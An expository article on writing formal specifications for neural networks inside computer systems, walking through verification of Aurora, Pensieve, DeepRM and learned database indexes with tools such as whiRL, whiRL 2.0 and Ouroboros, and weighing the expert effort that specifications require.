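# Writing specifications for neural networks in computer systems: what expert effort costs and what can replace it

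## Neural networks inside computer systems, and what it means to specify one

Computer systems make many small decisions without human input. An Internet sender decides how fast to transmit, a video player chooses which picture quality to fetch next, and an operating system chooses which program to run. Experts have traditionally written the rules for these decisions by hand, but over the past decade researchers have also trained neural networks to make them. A neural network is a function whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs score well on a chosen measure. A learned component is a neural network that makes a decision or a prediction inside a computer system, usually in place of a hand-designed rule.

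A person can't tell from a good average score what the component will do in any particular situation, and can learn very little by reading its weights. Ruling out bad behaviour first requires a specification, which is a statement of good behaviour precise enough for a program to check.

### Pensieve and Aurora

Streaming services cut a video into chunks of a few seconds and store each chunk at several bitrates. The player picks a bitrate for each chunk, a task called adaptive bitrate (ABR) streaming. Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017), in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, trained a network called Pensieve to make this choice. Their test video had 48 chunks of about four seconds each, at six bitrates: 300, 750, 1200, 1850, 2850 and 4300 kilobits per second. Before each download, Pensieve receives the throughput and duration of the last eight downloads, the size of the next chunk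 at every bitrate, the seconds of video in the buffer, the number of chunks left and the last bitrate chosen. It outputs a probability for each bitrate.

The training goal is a score for the viewer's quality of experience. Write Rₙ for the bitrate of chunk n, q(Rₙ) for the quality a viewer perceives at that bitrate, and Tₙ for the time the picture froze while the chunk downloaded. The score is then

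Σ q(Rₙ) − μ Σ Tₙ − Σ |q(Rₙ₊₁) − q(Rₙ)|

so that high quality counts in favour, and freezes and jumps in quality count against. In the simplest version q is just the bitrate in megabits per second and μ is 4.3, which means that one second of frozen picture cancels a whole chunk at the top bitrate. Training took place in a simulator, by reinforcement learning: the network tries out bitrates, and an algorithm shifts the weights toward the choices that earned more than expected. Mao and colleagues report average scores 12 to 25 per cent above those of the best existing method.

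Aurora does congestion control, which means deciding how fast a sender puts packets on a network that it shares with others. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, divided time into short intervals and described each interval by three numbers. The latency gradient shows whether delay is rising or falling. The latency ratio is the current average delay divided by the lowest average so far on that connection, and the sending ratio is the number of packets sent divided by the number acknowledged. Aurora receives these numbers for the last several intervals and outputs a single number a. A positive a multiplies the sending rate by 1 + 0.025a, and a negative a divides it by 1 − 0.025a, so an output of 1 speeds the sender up by 2.5 per cent. The reward in training was

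10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss

with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a share of the packets sent.

CUBIC, the hand-designed algorithm that Linux uses by default, halves its rate after any loss, even one unrelated to congestion, such as a loss during a handover between mobile base stations. Aurora, the learned policy, kept a link busy through random losses of this kind. Jay and colleagues trained it on links of 1.2 to 6 megabits per second. Only testing showed that it could use links of up to 128 megabits per second almost fully, and that it did poorly on links with a delay of one millisecond, where the test equipment added noise that was absent from training.

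### How far learned components have spread

*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) lists 13 systems that researchers had built around neural networks and gives the number of neurons (the network's basic computing units) in each.

| Task | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Congestion control | Aurora 48 |
| Video streaming | Pensieve 384 |
| Traffic optimisation | AuTO 1,200 |
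| Packet classification | NeuroCuts 1,024 |
| Planning database queries | Neo about 1,500; another system 50 |
| Allocating computing resources and power | DeepRM 20; two others 96 and 30 |
| Scheduling jobs on a cluster | Decima 48 |
| Ordering the phases of a compiler | 68 |
| Placing computations on devices | Placeto twice its input size; another system 320 |

These networks are tiny. Eliyahu and colleagues suggest this is probably because experts have already reduced the input, in a congestion controller for example, to a few meaningful statistics, whereas an image classifier has to extract its own features from raw pixels. The small size matters because the computation needed to check a network can grow very quickly with the number of neurons.

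The list is five years old, and proposals have multiplied since. *CCLab* (2026) lists Orca and Sage among Aurora's successors. Orca periodically corrects an ordinary congestion controller, while Sage learns from recordings of hand-designed ones. *NetRL* (2026) proposes a single training method for video streaming, load balancing and congestion control. *Machine Learning-Driven Intelligent Memory System Design* (2026) proposes learned policies for the whole memory hierarchy, from on-chip caches to storage. *LDOS*, a SIGOPS blog article, describes a project at four American universities that aims to use learned policies throughout an operating system. The article also notes that Linux still defaults to CUBIC, 20 years after adopting it.

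Deployment is patchier. Tan (2026), in *Defining AI-Native Systems*, lists learned database indexes, memory allocators, caches and schedulers that run in production, though the list covers machine learning in general and not only neural networks. One such entry is Google's use of learned predictions of how long a virtual machine will run. According to *LAVA* (2024), this cut the computing capacity stranded on partly filled machines by about 3 per cent and raised the share of empty machines by 2.3 to 9.2 percentage points. Tan nevertheless describes all these systems as narrow successes that specialised teams built and still maintain by hand. In cloud service management, *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (2026) finds no noticeable impact on production. *GenAI for Systems* (2026) reports that operators who use learned memory policies typically surround them with rule-based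 checks and keep a conventional algorithm to fall back on.

The caution is partly because running even a small network can take more time than its decision saves, and because workloads drift away from the training data. *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (2025) also lists opaque behaviour and safety concerns among the things that keep neural policies out of many environments. Tan adds that engineers care about the worst case, where a hand-written rule often has a known bound and a network does not. He notes that verifying a network can recover a guarantee, but somebody then has to write the specifications, which is further work.

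### The form of a specification, and how a program checks it

Let f be the network, x an input, φ a condition on inputs (the precondition) and ψ a condition on outputs (the postcondition). A specification has the form

for all x: φ(x) ⇒ ψ(f(x))

In words, the output must meet the postcondition whenever the input meets the precondition. If the input does not meet the precondition, the specification does not constrain the output. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) and *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros* (Wei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) both use this form.

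The usual precondition is a box, which gives each input feature a lower and an upper limit; the papers call it a hyperrectangle. One rule that Eliyahu and colleagues wrote for Aurora says that a sender should slow down if delay has stayed near its minimum while at least half of its packets went missing. With ten intervals of history Aurora has 30 inputs, so the box needs 30 pairs of limits. The ten latency gradients must lie between −0.01 and 0.01, the ten latency ratios between 1.00 and 1.01, and the ten sending ratios at 2 or above, with no upper limit. The postcondition is a negative output. (A retrained version of Aurora breaks this rule.)

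Boxes are easy to read and verifiers accept them, but they are crude because each limit applies to only one feature. For example, Pensieve's past throughputs and download times depend on each other, so a box over both will include combinations that no real download could produce.

Testing cannot prove that a network obeys such a rule, because even a small box contains infinitely many inputs. Training cannot guarantee it either. Wei and colleagues point out that a network may fail to be monotonic even if all its training data came from a monotonic function. A verifier takes the network, the precondition and the negation of the postcondition, and searches for an input that satisfies both conditions. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the specification holds for every allowed input. It may also run out of time before it does either, which leaves the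 question undecided.

Eliyahu and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network. It has two inputs, here a and b, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result by zero. The claim is that the output is always positive, with no restriction on the inputs, so the verifier looks for any input whose output is zero or less. Take a = 1 and b = 1:

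- In the first layer, 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 stays 4, and −5 + 1 + 2 = −2 becomes 0.
- In the second layer, −2 × 4 + 1 = −7 becomes 0, and 3 × 4 − 3 = 9 stays 9.
- The output is 0 − 2 × 9 = −18.

So the claim is false. A program can find such a counterexample without guessing. As long as the same two neurons stay at zero, the network reduces to the linear formula −6a − 12b. This pattern of zeros can occur only where a + 2b is at least 0, and there the formula is never positive, so every input with this pattern breaks the claim. A verifier could in principle go through all the patterns and solve a linear problem for each.

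The number of cases to check can reach 2ⁿ for n hidden neurons. Practical tools therefore compute rough limits on the output over an entire box of inputs, and split the box where those limits are too loose to decide whether the property holds. Sequences of decisions are harder to check because Aurora's choice of rate affects the delays and losses it observes next. To check t decisions in a row, a verifier has to treat t copies of the network as one larger network, which raises the worst case to 2ᵗⁿ.

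### Why the right answer is hard to state

Specifications for image classification are easy to write. A person labels a picture as a stop sign, and the network must still give that label when the pixels change slightly. Chaudhary and colleagues contrast this with a video player, where it is hard to call any one choice of bitrate incorrect.

A small calculation with Pensieve's own score shows how difficult this is. Suppose the connection delivers a steady 2.4 megabits per second, the buffer holds 12 seconds of video and the last chunk came at 1850 kilobits per second. Another chunk at 1850 takes about 3.1 seconds to download and leaves the buffer slightly fuller. A chunk at 2850 takes about 4.75 seconds and drains the buffer by three quarters of a second. Neither choice freezes the picture, and both score 1.85 points, because the higher bitrate earns 2.85 for quality but loses 1.00 for the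 jump. The better choice therefore depends on the chunks still to come. The higher bitrate is safe with three chunks left, but the player could not sustain it for forty, and whether a spell of better picture is worth a later step down depends on the viewer. Mao and colleagues note that viewers differ widely in how they weigh quality, freezes and smoothness. The calculation also assumes a steady connection, which real players rarely have.

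Tan points out that the right decision sometimes can't be known, because knowing it would require seeing the outcome of the option not chosen. Bad decisions can also be hard to detect. The LDOS researchers observe that people can often spot a chatbot's mistake, while a wrong decision deep inside an operating system can be both catastrophic and hard to detect. Chaudhary and colleagues report that an earlier group noticed Pensieve systematically avoiding two of its bitrates, 1200 and 2850, and improved its performance by restoring them. This is a mild example of a fault that is hard to detect, because no single choice of 1850 would have looked like an error.

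Experts can agree on the extreme cases, such as choosing a low bitrate when the buffer is empty and the connection is failing, but a learned component has the least to contribute there. When Mao and colleagues assembled their network recordings, they excluded those with an average throughput of 6 megabits per second or more and those that dropped to 0.2 or below, because choosing a bitrate for them could be trivial.

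### The work that a specification takes

"Writing a specification" covers several jobs, which together make up the manual effort:

1. Choose the property, that is, decide which behaviour matters enough to demand.
2. Formalise it as limits on particular inputs and outputs.
3. Model the surroundings, by stating which inputs can occur and which can follow a given decision.
4. Check the rule itself: is its demand right everywhere in the box?
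5. Revise it when the inputs, the workload or the goals change.

Formalising a specification alone involves a fair amount of guesswork. Eliyahu and colleagues needed numbers for "low latency" and chose the limits quoted above, a choice they call "fairly ad hoc". To model the network's surroundings, they had to specify in their tool, whiRL, how one input leads to the next. For Aurora, the history shifts by one interval and gains a new entry. For Pensieve, the count of remaining chunks must also fall by one, and the recorded last bitrate must match the network's last output. If the model is too permissive, the verifier may return a counterexample that could never happen, which a person then has to recognise.

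Little of this work carries over to a new system. The verifier does, and so may a general form of rule, such as "the output never falls when this input rises", though someone still has to pick the input. But DeepRM, which assigns computing jobs to a cluster, receives a map of occupied resources and a queue of waiting jobs. A limit on the latency ratio doesn't apply there, so the expert has to redo at least the first four tasks on the list. Retraining the same network takes much less work, since one can rerun the old rules as long as the inputs keep their meaning. Experts who can write the specifications are also scarce. Tan remarks that few people have deep skill in both machine learning and systems.

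### Coverage and correctness

A finished set of specifications may leave most situations uncovered, or require the wrong behaviour in the situations it covers.

Coverage, which measures the first, is the share of inputs in a stated dataset or region that at least one specification constrains. It depends heavily on the choice of dataset. Chaudhary and colleagues, who derive specifications from older hand-designed algorithms, count only inputs for which the algorithms together rule out at least one possible output. A coverage of 90 per cent by that measure could be a much smaller share of all the inputs a video player encounters.

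A rule is correct if the output it demands is a good one. The rule "always choose 300 kilobits" has complete coverage, because it constrains every input Pensieve can receive, but it would ruin the service. A rule about empty buffers on failing connections may be indisputably correct but apply to only one decision in a thousand. Widening a box raises coverage but usually puts correctness at risk, because the box then includes inputs that nobody has examined. If experts have good reasons for a rule at buffers of 5 and 25 seconds, a box that spans both also imposes it at 15 seconds, where it may be wrong.

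A verifier cannot detect an error in the rule, because it only checks whether the network follows the rule. Suppose an expert mistypes a limit, so that the rule requires the lowest bitrate whenever the buffer is full. The verifier will then report sensible decisions as violations, each with a valid counterexample, and will pass only networks that make worse decisions.

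## Hand-written requirements for congestion control, video streaming and job scheduling

The most direct way to get specifications is to ask people who know a system what it should and should not do. Eliyahu and colleagues did this for Aurora, Pensieve and the job scheduler DeepRM. They wrote ten requirements, and their tool whiRL showed that the networks violated six. Four of the ten, those for DeepRM, came from *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (Kazak, Barrett and colleagues, 2019), which the same group wrote while building an earlier tool.

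### What a user of whiRL has to supply

whiRL treats a learned component and its surroundings as a system that moves from state to state. A state is one complete input to the network, which for Aurora means 30 numbers. The network makes a decision, the environment responds, and the response produces the next state. To check a requirement, the user provides:

1. The trained network, as a file from the machine-learning library TensorFlow.
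2. A lower and an upper limit for each input.
3. The initial states, given by a condition I(x).
4. The transition relation T(x, x′), which says whether state x′ can follow state x once the network has decided and the environment has responded.
5. A condition B(x) that picks out the bad states, or a condition G(x) that picks out the good ones.
6. The search length k, which is the number of consecutive decisions to examine.

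The network already exists, and choosing k takes little thought. Eliyahu and colleagues suggest starting with a small value and raising it as time permits. Everything else on the list requires someone who knows the system and can express that knowledge in a form a verifier accepts. Almost all verifiers accept only linear or piecewise-linear constraints, combined with "and", "or", "not" and "if". Pensieve's past throughputs and download times are related by division, which is not linear, so Eliyahu and colleagues held one of the two constant in their queries.

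### Safety, liveness and bounded liveness

A safety requirement says that the system never enters a bad state. To look for a violation, whiRL asks whether there are states x₁, …, xₖ such that

I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ (B(x₁) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ))

that is, a possible run of the system with at least one bad state in it.

A liveness requirement says that something good happens eventually, for example that a sender speeds up at some point if conditions stay excellent. One hesitant decision does not break such a rule. A violation is a run that returns to an earlier state without having passed through a good one, because the system could then go round the same loop for ever:

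I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ) ∧ (xₖ = x₁ ∨ … ∨ xₖ = xₖ₋₁)

A system could also avoid good states for ever without repeating itself exactly, and this search would miss it.

Pensieve can never return to an earlier state, because the number of remaining chunks falls with every decision. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore use bounded liveness, which drops the loop and asks whether the system can go from step m to step k without a good state:

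I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(xₘ) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ)

The user now also has to decide how long is too long, so m and k become part of the requirement.

All three searches are forms of bounded model checking, which examines only runs of limited length. If whiRL finds no violation within k steps, one may still occur at step k + 1.

### Joining k copies of the network

whiRL checks k decisions in one query by joining k copies of the network into one large network. The input condition requires the first copy to receive an initial state and each later copy to receive a state that can follow the previous one. The output condition requires at least one state to be bad or, for liveness, none to be good.

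Eliyahu and colleagues illustrate this with their two-input toy network. Both inputs stay between −1 and 1. They rise by at most ½ after a positive output and fall by at most ½ otherwise. The requirement the user wants to prove is that the output stays below 10. For k = 3, the joined network has six inputs and three outputs. The verifier looks for six input values that obey the rules for the inputs and make at least one output 10 or more. If it finds none, no run of three decisions breaks the requirement.

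For Aurora at k = 8, the joined network has 240 inputs and 384 hidden neurons. Most of those inputs are copies, because each new history keeps nine of the previous ten entries and adds one entry of three numbers. This leaves 30 + 7 × 3 = 51 numbers for the verifier to choose. Loops constrain the inputs further; in a loop of length two, for example, Aurora's history must alternate between the same two entries.

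### A transition relation that allows too much

Nobody can write down exactly how the Internet will respond to a sender. Where an exact transition relation is too complicated, Eliyahu and colleagues use a more permissive one, which must allow every step that can really happen and may allow some that cannot. A proof remains valid because it covers all the real runs, but a counterexample may be spurious because it may include a step that cannot happen.

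The transition relation that Eliyahu and colleagues describe for Pensieve covers the history, the count of remaining chunks, and the bitrate and size of the last chunk, but not the buffer. A real buffer drains during a download and gains four seconds of video when the chunk arrives, so it can't grow by more than four seconds per step. Without that rule, a verifier may include a run in which the buffer jumps from 4 seconds to 40 after a single chunk. If the network violated the property only on runs like this, the verifier would report a violation that no viewer could experience. Somebody would have to notice the jump, add the missing constraint and run the query again.

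### Four requirements for Aurora

Eliyahu and colleagues checked networks that differ slightly from the published ones. Aurora uses a smooth activation function that their verifier cannot handle, so they replaced it with a piecewise-linear one and retrained the network, which then earned similar rewards. Pensieve and DeepRM output probabilities, but whiRL handles only deterministic decisions, so they trained versions that always take the highest-scoring option. They ask readers to take the violations "with a grain of salt" because of these changes, and also because some of the systems already include sanity checks that override the network and the results depend heavily on the training data and the length of training.

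The Aurora requirements use two descriptions of the last ten intervals. Write g for the latency gradient, l for the latency ratio and s for the sending ratio of an interval:

Clear: −0.01 ≤ g ≤ 0.01, 1.00 ≤ l ≤ 1.01 and s = 1 in all ten intervals

Lossy: the same limits on g and l, but s ≥ 2 in all ten intervals

On a clear link, delay is steady and close to its minimum, and every packet arrives. The lossy case is the box given earlier for the rule about slowing down. It can arise when the network has little room to queue packets and so drops them. Let y be Aurora's output, which is positive for speeding up and negative for slowing down. Every state counts as an initial state because a congestion controller should recover from any starting point.

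| Requirement | Violation to look for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On a clear link, Aurora does not keep the same rate for ever (liveness) | A loop with Clear ∧ y = 0 in every state | None found for k ≤ 10 |
| On a clear link, Aurora eventually speeds up (liveness) | A loop with Clear ∧ y ≤ 0 in every state | Found at k = 2 |
| On a lossy link, Aurora slows down at once (safety) | A state with Lossy ∧ y ≥ 0 | Found at k = 1 |
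| On a lossy link, Aurora eventually slows down (liveness) | A loop with Lossy ∧ y ≥ 0 in every state | None found for k ≤ 8; no answer within 24 hours for k = 9 and 10 |

The failure to speed up is the most serious. When network conditions are perfect, Aurora keeps slowing down until it reaches the lowest possible rate, and then stays there. A user's download would be very slow even though the link was almost idle. This behaviour still satisfies the requirement not to keep the same rate for ever, because slowing down counts as a change.

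In the counterexample for the lossy link, Aurora outputs exactly 0, and so holds its rate, while losses are high and fluctuating. It does not seem to get stuck there, since whiRL found no loop of this kind up to k = 8. Checking this last requirement took seconds up to k = 3, minutes up to k = 6 and hours at k = 7 and 8, while the other three requirements took seconds.

### Two requirements for Pensieve

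Let b be the seconds of video in the buffer, d the recorded download times in seconds, and R the bitrate that Pensieve chooses. The lowest bitrate is 300 kilobits per second. Each run starts after one chunk has arrived at the second-lowest bitrate. Both requirements are forms of bounded liveness.

When downloads are fast, Pensieve should not stream the whole video at the lowest bitrate. A violation is a run in which every one of the k states satisfies

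b ≥ 4 ∧ d < 4 ∧ R = 300

whiRL found one for every k from 2 to 8. At k = 8 it is a 36-second video in which every chunk after the first comes at the lowest quality.

When downloads are slow and the buffer is nearly empty, Pensieve should not keep choosing anything higher than the lowest bitrate. Here a violation is a run in which every state satisfies

b = 4 ∧ d > 4 ∧ R > 300

whiRL found none for k from 2 to 8. The longest queries took about an hour. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the training score explains the difference between the two results, because it penalises a frozen picture so heavily that the network learned to be cautious.

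The formula for fast downloads is meant to describe excellent conditions, but it also covers some poor ones. A four-second chunk at 300 kilobits per second contains 1,200 kilobits. If the connection has dropped to 310 kilobits per second, the chunk arrives in 3.9 seconds, which counts as fast. A chunk at the next bitrate, 750 kilobits per second, would take 9.7 seconds. With little more than four seconds of video in the buffer, playback would freeze for over five seconds. The lowest bitrate is therefore the right choice, but a player that sticks to it violates the requirement. Eliyahu and colleagues report that the inputs in their counterexamples showed that higher resolutions were possible, so those violations are probably genuine. But checking a better player could produce the harmless case as a counterexample, and a developer who retrained the network to remove it would make the service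 worse.

### Four requirements for DeepRM

DeepRM decides which queued job to start on a cluster, or whether to wait. In the version Eliyahu and colleagues checked, the cluster has 10 units of processing power and 10 of memory. A small job needs one unit of each for one time step, and a large job needs the whole cluster for 20 time steps. Here u is the share of both resources in use, q is the queue and a is the action. All four requirements are safety requirements.

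| Requirement | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With half the cluster free and five small jobs waiting, start one | u = 50% ∧ q = five small ⇒ a ≠ wait | Holds |
| With the whole cluster free and one large job waiting, start it | u = 0% ∧ q = one large ⇒ a ≠ wait | Violation at k = 1 |
| With the cluster full and five small jobs waiting, wait | u = 100% ∧ q = five small ⇒ a = wait | Violation at k = 1 |
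| With the cluster full and five large jobs waiting, wait | u = 100% ∧ q = five large ⇒ a = wait | Violation at k = 1 |

The first two results are somewhat uncertain. Eliyahu and colleagues report that the requirement about five small jobs holds, but the sentence explaining this result describes the requirement about a single large job.

A later proof supports the tabulated result. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) re-examined DeepRM with an extended tool, whiRL 2.0. It proved that when the queue holds five identical jobs, either all small or all large, the network always prefers starting the job in position two to waiting, however much of the cluster is in use. So DeepRM starts a job when half the cluster is free, as it should, but it would also try to start one when there is no room. This is why it passes one requirement and fails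 the two about a full cluster. The proof does not cover the failure with a single large job, because the queue is then not full. The requirement that DeepRM passes would have looked reassuring on its own, but the experts found the fault because they had also written requirements that call for waiting.

### Why the requirements describe extreme conditions

All ten requirements cover unusual situations. Aurora's four apply when no packets are lost or at least half are, with delay within one per cent of its minimum for ten intervals in a row. They don't restrict what Aurora does when a tenth of the packets are lost and delay is 30 per cent above the minimum. Pensieve's two apply when every recorded download was faster than playback, or when every one was slower and only one chunk is left in the buffer. DeepRM's four apply when the cluster is empty, half full or full, with one job in the queue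 or five identical ones. None covers a queue of different jobs competing for limited capacity, which is the main reason to have a scheduler. The DeepRM requirements are also very narrow because Kazak and colleagues encoded the jobs, their resource needs and the backlog as fixed values.

Eliyahu and colleagues say they wanted to check Pensieve in situations "where the desirable actions are clear". To write a rule for the earlier example of a steady 2.4 megabits per second, an expert would first have to decide how much the viewer dislikes a change in quality. Experts agree on the rules for extreme conditions because those rules don't depend on that decision.

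This makes the requirements easy to defend, and they were worth checking because the networks broke six of them. A failure in an obvious case is also more useful to a developer than a disputed failure in a subtle one. Eliyahu and colleagues repeated their Aurora and Pensieve checks during training, which lasted seven episodes for Aurora and ten for Pensieve. The Aurora requirements that held at the end already held after the first episode, and the others never held. Pensieve also did its learning very early. Eliyahu and colleagues suggest that the rewards penalize a few bad outcomes so severely that the network quickly learns to avoid those and never learns the rest. If so, more training of the same kind would not help, and the developer should change the reward or add a rule that overrides the network.

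But a network could satisfy all ten requirements and still make poor decisions most of the time. Chaudhary and colleagues later found that hand-written requirements covered few of the recorded observations.

### Stability instead of a right answer

A second group of experts looked at Pensieve and chose almost entirely different properties. Dethise, Canini and Narodytska, in *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification*, mostly avoided saying which bitrate is right. They took an input p, noted which bitrate the network ranked highest, and asked how far the inputs would have to move before that choice changed. Write rᵢ for the range of input feature i. The property is

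for all x: (|xᵢ − pᵢ| ≤ ε · rᵢ for every i) ⇒ f(x) and f(p) rank the same bitrate highest

They tested two inputs. One was invented, with constant throughput and an average buffer. The other came from the test data and left the network undecided between several bitrates. Changing the network's decision required a shift of 8.1 per cent of each feature's range for the first input and 4.2 per cent for the second. When only the buffer reading could change, the required shifts were 33.5 and 14.0 per cent. An expert still has to decide which ε is good enough, and there is no generally accepted value for video players.

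Dethise and colleagues also let one group of inputs take any value, as if the readings had been lost. In both cases, wrong values for past throughput or the previous bitrate could change the decision, but wrong values for the sizes of the next chunk could not, even if the chunk at 750 kilobits per second appeared to be as large as the one at 4300. This stability counts as a success in a robustness test, but it may well be a fault, because a player should react when the chunk it is about to download is nearly six times its usual size. A stability requirement treats the network's present decision as correct, which is doubtful here.

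Dethise and colleagues fixed all of Pensieve's inputs except buffer and throughput, then mapped where it switches from one bitrate to another. With six seconds in the buffer and a throughput below 1250 kilobits per second, it always picks 300 kilobits per second, whether the last chunk came at 300 or 750. A network operator can look at such a map and decide whether the behaviour is sensible, without having written a rule beforehand. The researchers also proved that 1200 kilobits per second is never Pensieve's most likely choice under conditions meant to favour that bitrate.

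Dethise and colleagues wanted network operators with no training in verification to be able to write properties. Their tool provides building blocks for saying that a variable has a fixed value, lies in a range, comes from a list or is the largest of several. It can also infer limits on the inputs from a dataset. If a feature takes only a few distinct values, the tool allows only those. Otherwise, it uses the smallest and largest values in the dataset as limits. This automates part of modelling the environment, though a person must still write any constraint that links several features. Most queries finished within 20 seconds, but one about missing download times reached the one-hour limit.

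### Searching for the thresholds

Eliyahu and colleagues suggested that a program might work out the conditions under which a requirement holds, so that experts don't have to set ad hoc limits for terms such as "low latency". whiRL 2.0 does this for some requirements.

Aurora should slow down at once on a lossy link, but it does not always do so when "lossy" means a sending ratio of at least 2. The user keeps the requirement that the output be negative, marks the sending ratio as the input to vary and sets an upper limit, say 10. whiRL 2.0 then runs a binary search. The verifier first checks whether Aurora always slows down when all ten ratios lie between 5.5 and 10. If there is a counterexample, whiRL 2.0 tries 7.75 to 10, and if there is none, it tries a wider range. The search takes a few seconds and stops once it has located the turning point to within 1. Aurora also sometimes slows down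 on a clear link, and a similar search, which fixes the inputs and varies the output, finds a limit on how sharply it can do so.

Amir and colleagues call the results invariants. In the slides for their conference talk, they describe the method as a search for the "2nd best" behaviour, because it starts from a requirement that the network has failed and looks for a weaker one that it meets. The expert no longer has to guess a threshold, but still has to choose the property, the relevant inputs and the limits on the other inputs, and describe the transitions. The computed threshold shows only where the network does slow down, so adopting it as the specification produces a rule that the network cannot fail. A person still has to decide whether the network should slow down at a ratio of 3.

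The threshold can still help describe what a network has learned. Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until they earned similar rewards, but the copies learned different rules for conditions outside their training. Some failed to slow down only when the highest sending ratio in the history was at least twice the lowest. For others, only the absolute size of the ratios mattered.

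whiRL 2.0 also removes the limit on the length of a run. Its method, k-induction, ignores the initial states and asks whether k consecutive states without a good one can occur anywhere. If they cannot, then no run of any length can avoid good states for ever. Amir and colleagues proved in this way, with k = 5 and about four and a half hours of computing, that Aurora always slows down eventually on a lossy link.

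Amir and colleagues also report a proof, with k = 2, that Aurora always speeds up eventually on a clear link. In the earlier counterexample, it slows down to its minimum rate, and both results can't be true of the same network with the same limits. They say they used the earlier formulation and do not comment on the conflict. They may have checked a differently trained copy, in which case a proof about one copy of Aurora may not hold for another.

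For Pensieve, they proved a weaker version of the slow-download requirement in about 20 minutes. This version requires only that the highest bitrate is never the most likely choice, whereas Eliyahu and colleagues wanted the player to drop to the lowest. It also assumes that all recent downloads took equally long, between 4 and 15 seconds.

Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Reinfier and Reintrainer*, extended the search for thresholds to several numbers at once. The user still writes the requirements, in a small purpose-built language, but leaves some of the numbers open and gives each a range and a precision. The program then looks for breakpoints, the values at which the verifier's answer changes from "proven" to "falsified". The results also guide training. Suppose the output should be above 0 for every positive input. A verifier alone would show only that an early version of the network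 fails. The search might show that this version's output is always above −5 and that a later version's is always above −2, so training is moving in the right direction. Yang and colleagues use the remaining gap to adjust the reward, and they alternate training and verification until the network meets every requirement.

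## Three templates for five systems: database indexes, memory, query planning, storage and Bloom filters

Experts wrote the requirements for Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM one at a time. Wei and colleagues instead looked for kinds of rules that recur across systems. From existing proposals, mostly for databases and operating systems, they drew three templates that a person fills in for each system. They then wrote specifications for five learned components and built Ouroboros, a program that retrains a network until a verifier can prove that it meets its specification.

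### The three templates

A reachability specification is the basic rule with a precondition and a postcondition under another name. With X for the allowed inputs and Y for the acceptable outputs, it reads

for all x in X: f(x) ∈ Y

A monotonicity specification compares two inputs, x and x′. If no feature of x is smaller than the same feature of x′, then output number j must not be smaller either:

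for all x, x′ in X: (xᵢ ≥ x′ᵢ for every i) ⇒ f(x)ⱼ ≥ f(x′)ⱼ

Ouroboros checks this by computing limits on the network's slope over a box. If the slope cannot be negative anywhere in the box, the output never falls. If the limits are too loose to tell, the program halves the box and tries again.

A probabilistic specification allows exceptions. For an input x drawn at random from X,

Pr(f(x) ∈ Y) > P

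The network is deterministic, so the probability is the share of X in which the rule holds. Ouroboros splits X into smaller boxes, verifies each one and adds up the volume of the safe boxes until the total exceeds P. By default it treats all inputs as equally likely, but a user can supply another distribution.

| Component | What it predicts | Template | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database index | The position of a record, from its key | Reachability | The prediction is within 1,000 positions of the true one |
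| Memory manager | How long a program will keep a block of memory | Reachability | The predicted lifetime class is at most one class away from the expected class |
| Cardinality estimator | How many rows a database query will return | Monotonicity | If one query asks for a subset of another's rows, its estimate is not higher |
| Storage latency predictor | Whether a read or write will be fast or slow | Monotonicity | A longer queue never turns a slow prediction into a fast one |
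| Bloom filter | Whether an item belongs to a fixed set | Probabilistic | At most 2.5 per cent false positives |

### One formula for a whole database index

A database keeps its records sorted by key, and an index finds a record's position from its key. The conventional index is a B-tree, a kind of search tree. A learned index uses a neural network to predict the position and then searches nearby, so it needs a bound ε on the prediction error. A developer can check the bound for keys in the database by running the network on each one. But people also search for ranges whose end points are not in the database, such as orders 5 to 12 when there is no order 5, and there are far too many missing keys to test.

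Tan, Zhu and Guo (2021), in *Building Verified Neural Networks with Specifications for Systems*, the workshop paper that introduced Ouroboros, give an example in which keys 2, 8 and 14 have positions 0, 1 and 2. Key 5 is missing, but if somebody inserted it, it would go between keys 2 and 8. The later paper turns this observation into a formula. Let Kᵢ and Kᵢ₊₁ be neighbouring keys in the database, and DB(K) the true position of key K. Then

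for all k in [Kᵢ, Kᵢ₊₁]: DB(Kᵢ) − ε ≤ f(k) ≤ DB(Kᵢ₊₁) + ε

If ε = 100, the precondition for the gap between keys 2 and 8 is the box 2 ≤ k ≤ 8, and the output must lie between −100 and 101. For the gap between keys 8 and 14, the output must lie between −99 and 102. Key 8 belongs to both boxes, so its prediction must lie between −99 and 101, which is exactly 100 either side of its true position.

A program can fill in this formula for every pair of neighbouring keys. In the workshop paper, Tan and colleagues used a slightly different formula, with a box around each key instead of each gap, and obtained about 190,000 rules from 190,000 keys. The boxes cover the whole range from the smallest key to the largest, and keys outside it need one extra box at each end. The expert had to decide that a bounded error is what matters and choose ε.

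The index's two-stage design did add some work. In the 2021 version, a small network chose one of ten linear models, which then predicted the key's position. Tan and colleagues divided the sorted keys into ten parts, one for each model, and required the network to choose the right model or one of its neighbours. Each linear model had to be accurate for its own part and for any keys the network sent to it by mistake. All the numbers came from the sorted keys, but a person had to work out this division.

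### Why the formula needs a known answer

Tan and colleagues argue that computer systems suit verification because their inputs and outputs have clear meanings, whereas nobody can say which films should be recommended to a new user. But clear meanings don't always settle what the output should be. Pensieve's inputs are measured in seconds and megabits, yet people can still disagree about which bitrate it should choose.

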